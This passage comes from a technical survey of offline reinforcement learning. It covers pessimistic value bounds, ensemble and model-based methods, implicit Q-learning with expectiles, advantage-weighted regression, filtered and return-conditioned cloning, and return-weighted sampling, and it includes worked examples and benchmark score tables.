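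The bound suits mixed-quality logs because it does not depend on how much poor behaviour the log holds or how well the log covers bad actions. Many earlier guarantees required the log to cover everything that any policy might do. This one requires coverage only of the good policy's own path. With that coverage, in the setting that Jin and colleagues analysed in most detail, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√K for K logged trajectories. They also proved that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

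This theory supports pessimism in general more than it supports CQL. The margin in pessimistic value iteration depends on the number of examples, but CQL's penalty depends on an action's share of the log. Suppose the three-action state occurs 1,000 times and returns have a standard deviation of 1. A margin of 4/√N lowers left from 2 to 1.86 and right from 10 to 9.72, so pessimistic value iteration still chooses right. CQL with α = 5 chooses left, and would even with a million examples. Kumar and colleagues' theory allows α to shrink as the log grows, but this requires knowing how far to reduce it.

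Simple counts don't work when states are continuous, so the margin has to come from a model of how errors generalise. No known method gives a reliably valid margin for a deep network.

### When good coverage is still not enough

The 1/√K result also depends on what the value function can represent. Jin and colleagues assumed that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features of the state and action. Every Bellman target is then linear in those features, so fitting a target introduces no systematic error.

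In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) proved that the weaker assumption that every policy's true Q-function is linear in the features is not enough, even when the log covers all d feature directions as evenly as possible. In the worst case, any algorithm still needs at least on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error. With d = 20 features and H = 10 steps, that is on the order of 10 billion samples.

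With a single step, the problem is ordinary linear regression and needs relatively few samples, but over several steps each round of estimation can multiply the previous round's errors. The same obstacle applies to finding a good policy. Wang and colleagues add a first decision between a fixed reward of 0.5 and entering the hard problem, so choosing correctly requires knowing the hard problem's value.

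Covering every feature direction is different from covering every state. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) addressed state coverage in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*. They required the log to give every state-action pair at least a sixteenth of the probability that any policy could give it at any step. They also gave the learner two candidate functions that include the true Q-function of every policy. The number of samples needed can still grow with the cube root of the number of states, and a continuous problem has no limit on the number of states.

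The construction by Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues is difficult because the log covers too much. It includes states that no policy can reach, and these create misleading correlations with the states that matter. Real logs come from running policies, so they proved another version for logs of that kind. In that version, the amount of data required grows with the smallest of roughly the cube root of the number of states, 2^(C/32) and 2^(1/(1−γ)), where C measures how poor the coverage is. At C = 64, the lowest value the theorem allows, 2^(C/32) is only 4, so the result becomes restrictive only when coverage is considerably worse.

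These worst-case results concern specially constructed problems and do not show that learning from robot logs is this hard. But they apply to every algorithm, including pessimistic ones. One known way to avoid them is to assume completeness, meaning that applying a Bellman update to any function in the class gives another function in the class. Adding a single function to the class can break this property, so a more flexible network does not necessarily come closer to satisfying it.

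### Ensembles as a measure of uncertainty

Disagreement between several Q-networks is a practical substitute for a count-based margin. In *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, An, Moon and colleagues (2021) introduced SAC-N, which trains SAC with N Q-networks and uses the lowest of their estimates in both the Bellman target and the policy update. If the estimates follow a normal distribution, the lowest falls below their mean by about 0.6 standard deviations for N = 2, 1.5 for N = 10 and 3 for N = 500. SAC-N therefore penalizes an action according to how much the Q-networks disagree about it, and has no term for how common the action is. It averaged 84.5 on 18 D4RL locomotion datasets, compared with 73.7 for CQL in the same tests. But it needed 200 to 500 Q-networks on some Hopper datasets, including 500 on hopper-medium, which probably explains why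 20 had failed so badly in Kumar and colleagues' test.

An and colleagues traced this requirement to critics that were too alike. If all the critics' value estimates slope the same way around a logged action, they are also similar for nearby unlogged actions, so the penalty there is small. Their second algorithm, EDAC (ensemble-diversified actor-critic), adds a loss term that pushes those slopes apart. It averaged 85.2 with fewer than 50 networks on the Hopper tasks, and ran faster than CQL. Diversity made the largest difference on the 25 human demonstrations of the pen task, where SAC-N scored 9.5 and EDAC 52.1. Neither method did well on the harder hand tasks. The approach remains in use, and *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes SAC-N's frequent need for large ensembles as a problem to solve.

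### Pessimism about a learned model

Another option is to learn a model of the environment and be pessimistic about its predictions. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) trained an ensemble of networks to predict the next state and reward, then trained a policy partly on short simulated trajectories that start from logged states. It reduced each simulated reward to r − λu(s, a), where u is the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts. If u correctly bounds the model's error, the final policy does at least as well as any other policy, minus a penalty for the uncertainty along that other policy's simulated path. Jin and colleagues' result has the same form, but the u used in practice is not guaranteed to bound the error. MOPO did best on the mixed-quality medium-replay logs, scoring 67.5 on Hopper, where no method without a learned model exceeded 11.8. On Hopper's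 medium-expert log, it scored 23.7, while cloning scored 111.9. MOPO could also exceed the logged behaviour on a new task. When trained on a log of a HalfCheetah learning to run, with new rewards for jumping, it achieved a return of 4,017, more than twice that of the best logged attempt.

In *COMBO*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) argued that such uncertainty estimates are often inaccurate, and instead applied CQL's idea to model-generated data. COMBO lowers Q-values on state-action pairs from the model's trajectories and raises them on logged pairs, so it needs no estimate of the model's error. The critic also learns about states outside the log, and under certain conditions its lower bound is tighter than CQL's. COMBO had the highest score on 9 of 12 D4RL locomotion datasets. Unusually, its designers chose important settings without running policies in the simulator. They picked the settings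 that gave model-generated pairs the lowest Q-values relative to logged pairs. COMBO and MOPO share many components, and *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced a single framework in which researchers can combine MOPO's reward penalty with COMBO's policy update.

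## 2021–2022: implicit value learning from logged actions only

Conservative critics, ensembles and learned models evaluate actions that are not in the log, and are designed to limit the resulting errors. In-sample learning avoids evaluating these actions by training value estimates only on logged ones. In the three-action example, it does not need to estimate the value of up.

### One step of improvement

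The simplest in-sample method estimates the value of the behaviour policy. In a log of complete trajectories, the next state s' comes with the action a' that the behaviour policy took there, so the Bellman target can be

r + γQ(s', a')

This is the target used in SARSA (state, action, reward, state, action), an older algorithm. With this target, Q(s, a) approximates the return from taking action a in state s and then following the behaviour policy.

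*Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) proposed improving the policy only once against this Q-function. The policy still has to stay near the logged actions, because Q is unreliable elsewhere, but its mistakes cannot affect the critic, unlike in an ordinary actor-critic method.

One-step learning beat the published results of iterative methods on a large part of D4RL, and it was simpler and less sensitive to hyperparameters. However, the comparison was partly unfair. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) pointed out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* that the one-step results used version 2 of the locomotion data, while the results for some older methods, including CQL, used version 0, which generally gives lower scores. On version 2, CQL totals 698.5 over nine locomotion datasets, the one-step method 684.6 and cloning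 466.7. The one-step method therefore trails CQL by about 1.5 points per dataset, which is a small gap for a much simpler method.

One-step learning can choose the wrong action when a good decision pays off only if later decisions are also good. Suppose an earlier state in the example offers two logged actions. "Stop" earns 5 and ends the attempt, while "continue" earns nothing and leads to the state with left, right and up. With γ = 0.9, continuing and then going right is worth 9. But the behaviour policy averages only 3.6 in the second state, so SARSA estimates the value of continuing as 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.24. The improved policy therefore stops and earns 5, even though it would go right if it reached the second state.

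A second round of evaluation and improvement would fix this example, but longer tasks need more rounds. Suppose a task has ten junctions, and half of the logged attempts that reach each junction take a wrong turn and fail. The behaviour policy's value at the entrance is then about a thousandth of the value of a policy that always turns correctly. Even if the correct turn has the highest true value, a small error in the network's estimates can hide the difference.

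### Replacing the maximum with an expectile

Kostrikov and colleagues' algorithm, implicit Q-learning (IQL), also evaluates only logged actions, but it estimates the value of the best ones instead of the average. It trains a second network, V(s), to summarize the Q-values of the actions logged in each state. V minimizes the average over logged pairs of

w · (Q(s, a) − V(s))²

where the weight w is τ if Q(s, a) is above V(s) and 1 − τ if it is below. The minimizing value is the τ-expectile of the logged Q-values. With τ = 0.5, both weights are equal and V is the ordinary mean. With τ = 0.9, an error on an action that is better than V counts nine times as much as an equally large error on an action that is worse, which pushes V upwards.

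In the three-action example, the upward and downward pulls balance when

τ · 0.2 · (10 − V) = (1 − τ) · 0.8 · (V − 2)

The table gives the solution for several values of τ and what each solution implies for the earlier choice between stopping for 5 and continuing.

| τ | V in the three-action state | Value of continuing (0.9 × V) | Better choice according to Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 3.60 | 3.24 | stop |
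| 0.7 | 4.95 | 4.45 | stop |
| 0.9 | 7.54 | 6.78 | continue |
| 0.99 | 9.69 | 8.72 | continue |

V approaches 10, the value of the best logged action, without any estimate for the action "up". It can't exceed 10 because it is always a weighted average of the logged values.

The Q-network then learns by minimizing the ordinary squared error

average of [ r + γV(s') − Q(s, a) ]²

Value training alternates between the two losses without using a policy. Each new Q-value enters the next estimate of V, so the value of a good outcome can propagate back through many decisions, as in Q-learning. Kostrikov and colleagues proved that, in the ideal case, V converges to the value of the best policy within the log's support as τ approaches 1. At τ = 0.5, IQL learns the behaviour policy's value, as SARSA does. Raising τ from 0.5 towards 1 therefore moves IQL from SARSA towards Q-learning restricted to logged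 actions.

In continuous problems, almost every logged state occurs only once, so the data rarely contain different actions to compare from the same state. IQL relies on the V-network to generalise between similar states, so that their logged actions serve as alternatives. This is less precise than the tabular argument suggests, because two nearby states may differ in value for reasons unrelated to the actions.

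Kostrikov and colleagues used a small U-shaped maze to show how IQL differs from one-step learning. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 10, and each move had a 25% chance of sending the agent to a random state. The log contained one optimal trajectory and 99 trajectories of random actions. One-step values faded too quickly with distance from the goal, which led to a poor policy. With τ = 0.95, IQL's values closely matched the optimal ones, and its policy was much better. Because the log contained a complete good trajectory, the maze tests finding rare good behaviour as much as stitching.

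### Why IQL needs two networks

Applying the asymmetric loss directly to Q, with r + γQ(s', a') as the target, would be simpler but would overestimate the value of actions that turned out well by luck. The targets for one action vary with random rewards and transitions as well as with the next action, and a high expectile gives more weight to high targets whatever their cause.

For example, suppose a safe action always earns 6, while a gamble earns 10 half the time and 0 otherwise. The gamble's true value is 5, but applying the 0.9-expectile to its outcomes gives 9, so the learner would choose the gamble. It would be treating the lucky outcomes as if the agent could choose them.

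IQL separates variation in outcomes from variation between actions. It first trains Q with a squared loss, which averages over outcomes and gives the gamble its correct value of 5. It then fits V to these averages across actions with an asymmetric loss. If the log contains each action equally often, V at τ = 0.9 is 5.9, just below the safe action's value of 6.

The averaging works only if the log has enough outcomes, so IQL does not remove the model bias described earlier, in which one lucky result makes a logged action look too good.

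### Why a very high τ can backfire

In theory, a τ close to 1 is best, but Kostrikov and colleagues used 0.9 for AntMaze and 0.7 for locomotion. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* reports ablations in which a higher τ lowered IQL's total score on the version 2 locomotion datasets by 16.2%.

A likely reason is that a high expectile depends heavily on a few large values, and with little data some of those values are wrong. Suppose the actions logged around some state all have a true value of 2, but one in twenty has a mistaken Q-value of 10. The resulting V is 2.4 at τ = 0.5, 4.6 at τ = 0.9 and 8.7 at τ = 0.99. This sensitivity lets IQL learn from a rare good action, but a rare overestimate raises V in the same way. IQL trains V on the lower of two Q-networks' estimates, which should reduce this problem but does not remove it.

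*Reinforcement learning with an expectile-based objective* (2026) gives a bound that makes the cost of a high τ more precise. For independent samples and τ of at least 0.5, the expected squared error of an estimated expectile is at most

(τ/(1 − τ))² · (mean squared distance of the values from the expectile) / (number of samples)

The first factor is 1 at τ = 0.5, 81 at 0.9 and 9,801 at 0.99, so the guarantee weakens quickly as τ increases. This is an upper limit, and actual errors may be much smaller.

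High values of τ can work well when the data are clean and plentiful. *QHyer* (2026), which presents a method for reaching specified goals, compared expectile estimates with the true best values in a small grid world. The estimates explained 78.1% of the variance at τ = 0.5 and 99.5% at τ = 0.99. Even in this setting, *QHyer* notes that a τ of 0.999 may overfit to a few high-value samples.

The best τ also depends on how rare the good behaviour is. If right made up only 1% of the logged actions in the example, V would be 2.7 at τ = 0.9 and 6.0 at τ = 0.99. Q would still be higher for right than for left, because the targets for those two actions don't depend on τ. CQL's penalty, by contrast, can reverse the ranking of logged actions. A low τ in IQL mainly harms earlier decisions, by making a route look worse than it is.

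### Advantage-weighted regression

Value learning gives IQL a Q-function and a V-function but no policy. To obtain one without evaluating unlogged actions, it uses advantage-weighted regression (AWR), a form of behaviour cloning that gives better actions more weight. The policy maximizes the average over logged pairs of

exp(η · [Q(s, a) − V(s)]) · log π(a|s)

The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much an action's value exceeds the state's reference value. The inverse temperature η controls how strongly the advantage affects each logged action's weight. With η = 0, every action has a weight of 1 and the method is ordinary behavior cloning.

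If the policy can represent any distribution, the solution is

π(a|s) ∝ β(a|s) · exp(ηQ(s, a))

where β is the behaviour policy. V cancels out because it is the same for every action in a state. In the example, η = 0.1 makes the policy go right about 36% of the time and earn about 4.9. With η = 1, it goes right more than 99% of the time and earns almost 10.

This is the same formula as for the earlier KL penalty, with α = 1/η. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) also derives the weighting from a KL-regularized objective. With α = 0.2, the KL-penalized policy nearly always went up because its fitted model of the log allowed that action. AWR with the equivalent η = 5 would instead go right almost every time, because the log contains no upward moves to copy. In continuous problems, a simple policy network can still average good actions into one that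 was never logged.

Repeating the policy step does not replace repeated value backups. With a fixed critic and an unrestricted policy, applying the same weighting twice doubles η. Choi and colleagues tested longer chains of policy updates with an IQL critic, using AWR for the first step and a related local update for the rest. The extra steps helped at some settings on Hopper's medium-replay data, but on expert data for Hopper and HalfCheetah they made the policy collapse at a setting where one step worked well.

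IQL is simple to write down, but its performance depends on implementation choices. In the ablations that tested τ, training the policy after the value networks instead of alongside them lowered the locomotion total by 16.3%, even though the policy does not affect IQL's value learning. Leaving out reward normalization lowered it by 17.2%.

### IQL on D4RL

Kostrikov and colleagues reported their main gains on AntMaze. These are their normalized scores on version 0 of the datasets:

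| Dataset | Cloning | One-step | TD3+BC | CQL | IQL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| umaze | 54.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 | 74.0 | 87.5 |
| umaze-diverse | 45.6 | 60.7 | 71.4 | 84.0 | 62.2 |
| medium-play | 0.0 | 0.3 | 10.6 | 61.2 | 71.2 |
| medium-diverse | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 53.7 | 70.0 |
| large-play | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 15.8 | 39.6 |
| large-diverse | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.9 | 47.5 |
| Total | 100.2 | 125.3 | 163.8 | 303.6 | 378.0 |

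IQL's advantage over CQL comes entirely from the medium and large mazes, and CQL has the higher combined score in the smallest maze. The one-step method almost never reached the goal in the larger mazes, even though the version tested also weighted logged actions by their advantage. This suggests that IQL does better than the one-step method because of how it learns values. Kostrikov and colleagues also varied τ within IQL and found that a larger τ improved AntMaze performance. This is stronger evidence that repeated backups matter, because it doesn't depend on comparing separate implementations.

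The size of the lead over CQL is less certain. All six CQL scores in the table match those in the original D4RL evaluation. In separate experiments that continued training online, Kostrikov and colleagues ran CQL themselves, and before the online training its scores on the same six datasets totaled only about 150, compared with 370 for IQL. By contrast, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Offline RL with No OOD Actions*, reported a CQL score of 38.4 on large-play, almost level with IQL's 39.6. On large-diverse they reported 31.6 for CQL and 47.5 for IQL. IQL seems to do better in the large mazes overall, but perhaps by much less than the first comparison suggested.

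IQL had no such advantage on locomotion. Its total on the nine version 2 datasets was 692.4, between the one-step method's 684.6 and CQL's 698.5. On the three medium-expert datasets, IQL totalled 287.8, below the 312.8 from cloning only the best 10% of trajectories. IQL led on medium-replay, with 212.8 against 179.0 for the same cloning method. Copying whole trajectories works well when half of them come from an expert, but on the replay logs it seems to help if a method can use good decisions from weaker attempts.

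On the version 0 kitchen datasets, IQL's total of 159.8 was only slightly above behavioral cloning's 154.5. On Adroit, IQL scored 118.1 and cloning scored 104.5. Kostrikov and colleagues set η to 10 for AntMaze, 3 for locomotion, and 0.5 for the kitchen and Adroit tasks, where they also added dropout to regularize the policy.

Speed probably contributed to IQL's popularity. A million updates took about 20 minutes, compared with 80 for a fast reimplementation of CQL. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (Bagatella, Albaba et al., 2026) uses IQL as one of its base algorithms because IQL is so widely adopted.

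### Making the values match the policy

IQL's two settings, τ and η, can conflict. In the example, with τ = 0.9, the learned Q-value of continuing is 6.78, higher than the 5 from stopping. But if η = 0.1, the extracted policy goes right only 36% of the time in the next state, so continuing is actually worth about 0.9 × 4.9 = 4.4. Xu and colleagues avoided this mismatch by deriving both the values and the policy from one objective with a penalty for departing from the behaviour policy. One of their algorithms, exponential Q-learning (EQL), sets V to (1/η) times the log of the average of exp(ηQ) over logged actions. In the example, V is 4.2 for η = 0.1 and 8.4 for η = 1. In *Extreme Q-Learning* (2023), Garg, Hejna and colleagues independently derived the same loss from the statistics of extreme values. With fixed settings for each group of tasks, their method totalled 386 on the version 0 AntMaze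 datasets, barely above IQL's 378, but tuning for each dataset raised this to 421. The exponential can make training unstable, which *Stabilizing Extreme Q-learning by Maclaurin Expansion* (2024) addresses with a polynomial approximation. Xu and colleagues' other algorithm, sparse Q-learning (SQL), uses a penalty closely related to CQL's and gives zero weight to logged actions whose values are too low.

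This filtering seems to help when most of a log is poor. Xu and colleagues mixed random and expert data and reduced the expert share from 30% to 5%. On Walker2d, SQL and EQL still scored close to 100 at 5%, while IQL's performance fell sharply. On HalfCheetah, IQL already performed poorly at 30%. Xu and colleagues attribute IQL's poor results to its V-loss, in which worse actions pull V down more strongly, even among very bad actions.

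Another experiment compared SQL with CQL on AntMaze logs with many of the transitions near the goal removed. In the large maze, CQL's score fell from 38.4 on the full log to 0 on the log with the most transitions removed, and its Bellman error rose from 13.5 to 300.5. SQL's score fell from 50.2 to 34.2, and its Bellman error rose from 1.4 to 2.6. Since the two methods use similar penalties, the result supports the idea that learning only from logged actions makes value estimates more stable when coverage is poor.

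## 2021–2025: filtering, reweighting and conditioning on returns

The value-based methods described so far evaluate individual actions. A simpler way to handle a mixed-quality log is to score each trajectory by its total logged reward, then imitate the successful ones with supervised learning. This requires no Q-function or bootstrapping.

### Filtered cloning

Filtered cloning sorts the trajectories by return, keeps the top fraction and clones those. In the three-action example, where 20% of the logged attempts go right, keeping the top 20% leaves only those attempts, so the clone earns 10 instead of 3.6. Keeping the top half also keeps some attempts that went left, so the clone goes right 40% of the time and earns 5.2 on average. The best fraction depends on how much of the log is good, which the user may not know.

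This filter also produces large gains on some D4RL logs other than halfcheetah-medium-expert. *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting* (Hong, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) compared cloning everything with cloning the top 10%. The filter raised the score from 27 to 63 on hopper-medium-replay and from 19 to 51 on walker2d-medium-replay, but lowered it slightly on halfcheetah-medium-replay, from 34 to 31. Neither version scored above 1 in the medium and large AntMaze mazes.

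### Asking for a high return

Return conditioning keeps the whole log and trains the policy to predict the logged action from the state and the return earned over the rest of the attempt. At test time, the user sets a high target return. Decision Transformer (Chen et al., 2021) does this with a transformer, the type of network used in language models, which predicts the next action from recent states, recent actions and the return still to come. After each step, the program lowers the target by the reward it just received.

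With unlimited data, the resulting policy is

π(a|s, g) = β(a|s) · P(g|s, a) / P(g|s)

where β is the behaviour policy, g is the requested return, and P(g|s, a) is the probability that a logged attempt earns g after taking action a in state s. In the example, asking for 10 makes the policy go right with probability 0.2 × 1/0.2 = 1. Asking for 2 makes it go left.

The transformer was not essential. *RvS* (2021) groups such methods under the name "reinforcement learning via supervised learning" and tests a much simpler network conditioned on either the average future reward or a goal. Emmons, Eysenbach and Levine (2022), in *Offline RL made easier*, explain that two fully connected layers were enough if they were wide (1,024 units). Averaged over 12 D4RL locomotion datasets, this network was competitive with Decision Transformer, CQL, TD3+BC and the one-step method. The value-based methods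 had an edge because they did especially well on the random datasets. They probably did so because a log of only poor attempts has no high-return examples for a return-conditioned network to imitate.

On AntMaze, conditioning the policy on a high return worked much less well than conditioning it on the goal's coordinates. With the coordinates, the simple network compared favourably with value-based methods. Emmons and colleagues suggest that routes to nearby goals are similar, so the network can generalise across space. But the comparison isn't quite equal, because the coordinates specify the task, whereas CQL and IQL have to learn it from the rewards.

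Conditioning on the return also fails to separate strategies that earn similar returns. *DRIVE* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in automated ad bidding. In similar market conditions, a high bid and a low bid can both be part of a good strategy, but a network that predicts a single action tends to output a bid in between, which may be too low to win the auction and too high to control costs. DRIVE instead predicts a mixture of bell curves and adds high-return actions retrieved from similar logged situations. It then uses a critic to choose among the candidates, which brings back the value estimates that return conditioning was meant to avoid. The paper reports consistent improvements on AuctionNet, a bidding benchmark.

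### Why whole-trajectory returns make stitching hard

Suppose one logged trajectory runs from A through B to a dead end and earns nothing. Another starts at E, passes through B and reaches C, where it earns 10. To collect the most reward starting from A, the best route follows the first trajectory to B and then the second to C.

Q-learning finds this route because bootstrapping carries the reward at C back through B to A, as in the earlier stitching example. Filtered cloning keeps only the successful trajectory, so it has no data about A. A return-conditioned policy was trained on A only with a return of 0. If the user asks for 0, the policy goes to B and then the dead end, as in the logged attempt. If the user asks for 10, the network receives a combination of state and return that never occurred in training.

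It might still work, because every logged attempt went from A to B, and at B a target return of 10 leads the policy to C. But the policy reaches B only by copying what the log always shows at A. If the log also contained many attempts that left A in another direction and earned nothing, nothing would steer the policy towards B.

In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) tested both situations with a point that moves around a wall towards a goal. Without the distracting trajectories, the RvS network did almost as well as the value-based methods, but Decision Transformer failed. It conditions on the whole history, and no logged attempt with that history had gone on to reach the goal. With the distracting trajectories, RvS failed too. TD3+BC also struggled, so learning values doesn't guarantee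 stitching either. Its cloning term probably contributed by pulling it in the wrong direction that was common in the data.

Even when the log could contain a complete good trajectory, such trajectories may be extremely rare. In the earlier task with ten junctions, where half the attempts take a wrong turn at each junction, only one attempt in 1,024 gets all the way through. Filtering and return conditioning both need that attempt, whereas Q-learning needs only enough examples of the correct turn at each junction. Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed a deterministic problem in which return conditioning needs on the order of 10^(H/2) samples for a task of H steps, or about 10 billion samples for 20 steps.

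They demonstrated a milder version with 100 random walks of 400 steps each. The reward was 1 for each step in the goal region and −1 for each step in a ring around it. A random walk that reached the goal usually spent longer in the ring, so high returns were very rare, and the return-conditioned policies never learned to get a positive return. When the reward rose gradually towards the goal, return-conditioned policies did well, though not as well as IQL.

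### Copying luck

Randomness causes a different problem. In the earlier example, a safe action always earns 6, and a gamble earns 10 half the time and nothing otherwise. If the log contains each equally often, an ordinary clone earns 5.5 on average. Every attempt that earned 10 took the gamble, so a policy conditioned on a return of 10 always gambles and earns 5 on average. Filtered cloning does the same if it keeps only the attempts that earned 10. More data would not help, because the policy correctly learns which action preceded a return of 10, when it should learn which action earns the most on average.

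In this example, the user could fix the problem by asking for 6, but that isn't always possible. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example in which both actions give a reward of either 1 or 0. Suppose the good action gives 1 with probability 0.9 but makes up only 10% of the log, and the bad action gives 1 with probability 0.1 and makes up the other 90%. Successful attempts with the good action are then 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of the log, and successful attempts with the bad action are 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. A policy conditioned on a reward of 1 therefore picks each action half the time and averages 0.5, and conditioning on 0 would do even worse. An average of 0.5 is better than the clone's 0.18, but averaging the logged rewards for each action would show that the good one earns 0.9.

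Brandfonbrener and colleagues also proved when return conditioning does work, given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible policy. They make three assumptions:

- **Return coverage:** from every starting state, the log reaches the requested return with probability at least α.
- **Near determinism:** for every state and action, the reward or next state differs from a fixed outcome with probability at most ε.
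- **Consistency:** the target falls by exactly the reward received at each step.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a task of H steps, the policy's expected return then falls short of the average requested return by at most

ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

If the environment is deterministic, ε is 0 and the policy achieves the return the user asks for. Asking for the best possible return therefore gives an optimal policy, provided the log contains that return. But the guarantee weakens quickly as randomness increases. With H = 100, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 120, which is uninformative because the total reward cannot exceed 100. The bound is loose for many problems, but for some it is provably tight up to a constant factor.

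Their analysis of filtered cloning gives similar conditions. The main difference is that filtering discards most of the data, while return conditioning can still use the poor attempts to learn how the return relates to the action.

On the D4RL datasets tested, TD3+BC and IQL beat both kinds of cloning and both return-conditioned methods in most cases, most clearly on AntMaze. On the 25 human demonstrations of pen twirling for the robot hand, however, Decision Transformer did best and TD3+BC was very unstable. With 5,000 expert trajectories for the same task, the value-based methods recovered. These results come from three seeds and report each method's best setting, so small differences mean little. D4RL's simulators are nearly deterministic, so luck can't explain return conditioning's weak scores there. The most likely causes are missing returns and the need for stitching.

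### When offline reinforcement learning should beat cloning

Because cloning a well-chosen part of the log works so well, it isn't obvious when value learning is worth the extra difficulty. Kumar and colleagues addressed this question in their 2022 comparison of the two approaches, which is also the source of the earlier bounds based on the coverage coefficient C∗. They deliberately favored cloning by giving it expert data.

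When the log comes from exactly the best policy, value learning has no advantage over cloning in the worst case. Any method can fall short of that policy by about |S|H/N (the number of states times the effective length of the task, divided by the number of transitions), and cloning's worst-case shortfall is no larger, up to logarithmic factors. The remaining mistakes occur in states that the log does not contain, so neither method has any information about them.

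Value learning can help when the log differs even slightly from the best policy's behaviour, for example because the robot starts from different positions at test time, and the task has few critical states. A state is non-critical if many actions are almost as good as the best one and the others are clearly worse. In a wide room, many directions lead to the door, but in the doorway only a few work. Cloning tries to reproduce the expert's exact choices everywhere, while a method that learns from rewards needs to find just one of the many good actions in the room. Kumar and colleagues proved that a policy-constraint method can do at least as well as cloning if an attempt meets about one critical state on average. The proof also assumes that the log visits states as often as the best policy does and contains every state-action pair a minimum number of times.

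Noise can help value learning further because, as in the earlier TD3 experiments, mistakes in the log show which actions to avoid. Kumar and colleagues assume that the log covers everything the best policy does reasonably often. They derive a shortfall that grows with √H for value learning on noisy data, compared with H for cloning on the same amount of expert data. The experiments are better evidence than this comparison. The analysis limits the total return to 1, but the setting that produces the √H figure also makes the bound on the shortfall larger than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

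In three multi-stage robot-arm tasks with camera images, the success rates were as follows, in percent:

| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL, expert data | CQL with offline tuning, expert data | CQL, noisy expert data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| open-grasp | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
| close-open-grasp | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| pick-place-open-grasp | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 | 85.7 |

The noisy logs were the same size as the expert ones but included failed attempts by a noisier version of the scripted expert. The jump from 23.5 to 85.7 probably reflects the data, since both figures come from CQL. Kumar and colleagues also note that the gap between noisy CQL and expert cloning was larger for the 80-step pick-place-open-grasp task than for the 40-step open-grasp task. This is weak evidence about the effect of task length, because there are only two tasks and they differ in other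 ways too. On seven Atari games, CQL with noisy expert data again did much better than expert cloning, and better than the one-step method trained on the same noisy data.

With expert data, CQL had an advantage over cloning only after tuning, and untuned CQL did worse than cloning on most tasks. The researchers tuned CQL using its learned Q-values, without test runs in the environment, but reported cloning's best checkpoint from training, which favoured cloning. Even after tuning, CQL scored 79.1% on the human door-opening data against cloning's 86.3%, and it never reached the goal in the large AntMaze maze, where cloning succeeded 4.8% of the time. In the medium maze, CQL and cloning scored about the same when all the logged attempts began in the usual place (55.9% and 53.2%), but CQL did better when the starting points were more varied (67.0% and 55.2%).

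The theory also covers filtered cloning. Filtering can lower C∗ by removing bad attempts, so filtered cloning can beat ordinary cloning on poor data. But filtering leaves fewer transitions to learn from, and Kumar and colleagues argue that filtered cloning's shortfall still grows in proportion to H.

### When poor attempts dominate the log

A noisy expert's behaviour is still close to good much of the time. Hong and colleagues studied a harder case, in which almost all of the logged data is poor. They argue that most offline methods use a penalty, a constraint or a cautious value estimate that keeps the learned policy close to the average logged behaviour. If training samples every transition equally often, that average mostly reflects the poor data. This happened in the earlier examples, where CQL with a strong penalty and TD3+BC in a long task both chose left because most of the logged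 actions went left.

Hong and colleagues leave the algorithms alone and change the sampling. Their return-weighting scheme gives trajectory i the weight

wᵢ ∝ exp(Gᵢ/α)

where Gᵢ is its return, rescaled so that the worst trajectory has 0 and the best has 1, and α controls how strongly the weights favour high returns. Every transition in the trajectory receives this weight. Training on the reweighted log is equivalent to training on a log from a different and usually better mixture of policies, so the same penalties now hold the learned policy close to better behaviour.

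For CQL, they set α to 0.2, which makes the best trajectory about 148 times as likely per transition as the worst. In the three-action example, this raises the share of samples with the action "right" from 20% to about 97%, and CQL's penalty then favours "right". For IQL and TD3+BC, they set α to 0.1, which raises the ratio to about 22,000. At that ratio, if 1% of the transitions come from an expert with a return of 1 and the rest have a return of 0, about 99.6% of the samples will come from the expert.

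A high return can also reflect an easy starting position. If half the attempts begin next to the goal, return weighting gives most of the weight to those and little to the harder starts. Advantage weighting corrects for this by using a simple regression to predict the return from the starting state, then subtracting that prediction from the actual return. The two schemes performed almost identically on the locomotion tasks, where all attempts begin in similar positions.

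To test the idea, Hong and colleagues mixed random data with between 1% and 50% expert or mediocre data for four simulated robots. They trained each method for a million updates with five seeds. Their full results for cloning show the effect clearly. These are normalized scores with expert data, rounded to whole numbers:

| Robot and share of expert data | Cloning, uniform sampling | Cloning, top 10% | Cloning, return weighting |
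| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker2d, 1% | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Walker2d, 5% | 1 | 1 | 101 |
| Walker2d, 10% | 3 | 1 | 106 |
| Walker2d, 50% | 1 | 25 | 108 |
| HalfCheetah, 1% | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| HalfCheetah, 5% | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| HalfCheetah, 10% | 2 | 77 | 76 |
| HalfCheetah, 50% | 80 | 40 | 92 |

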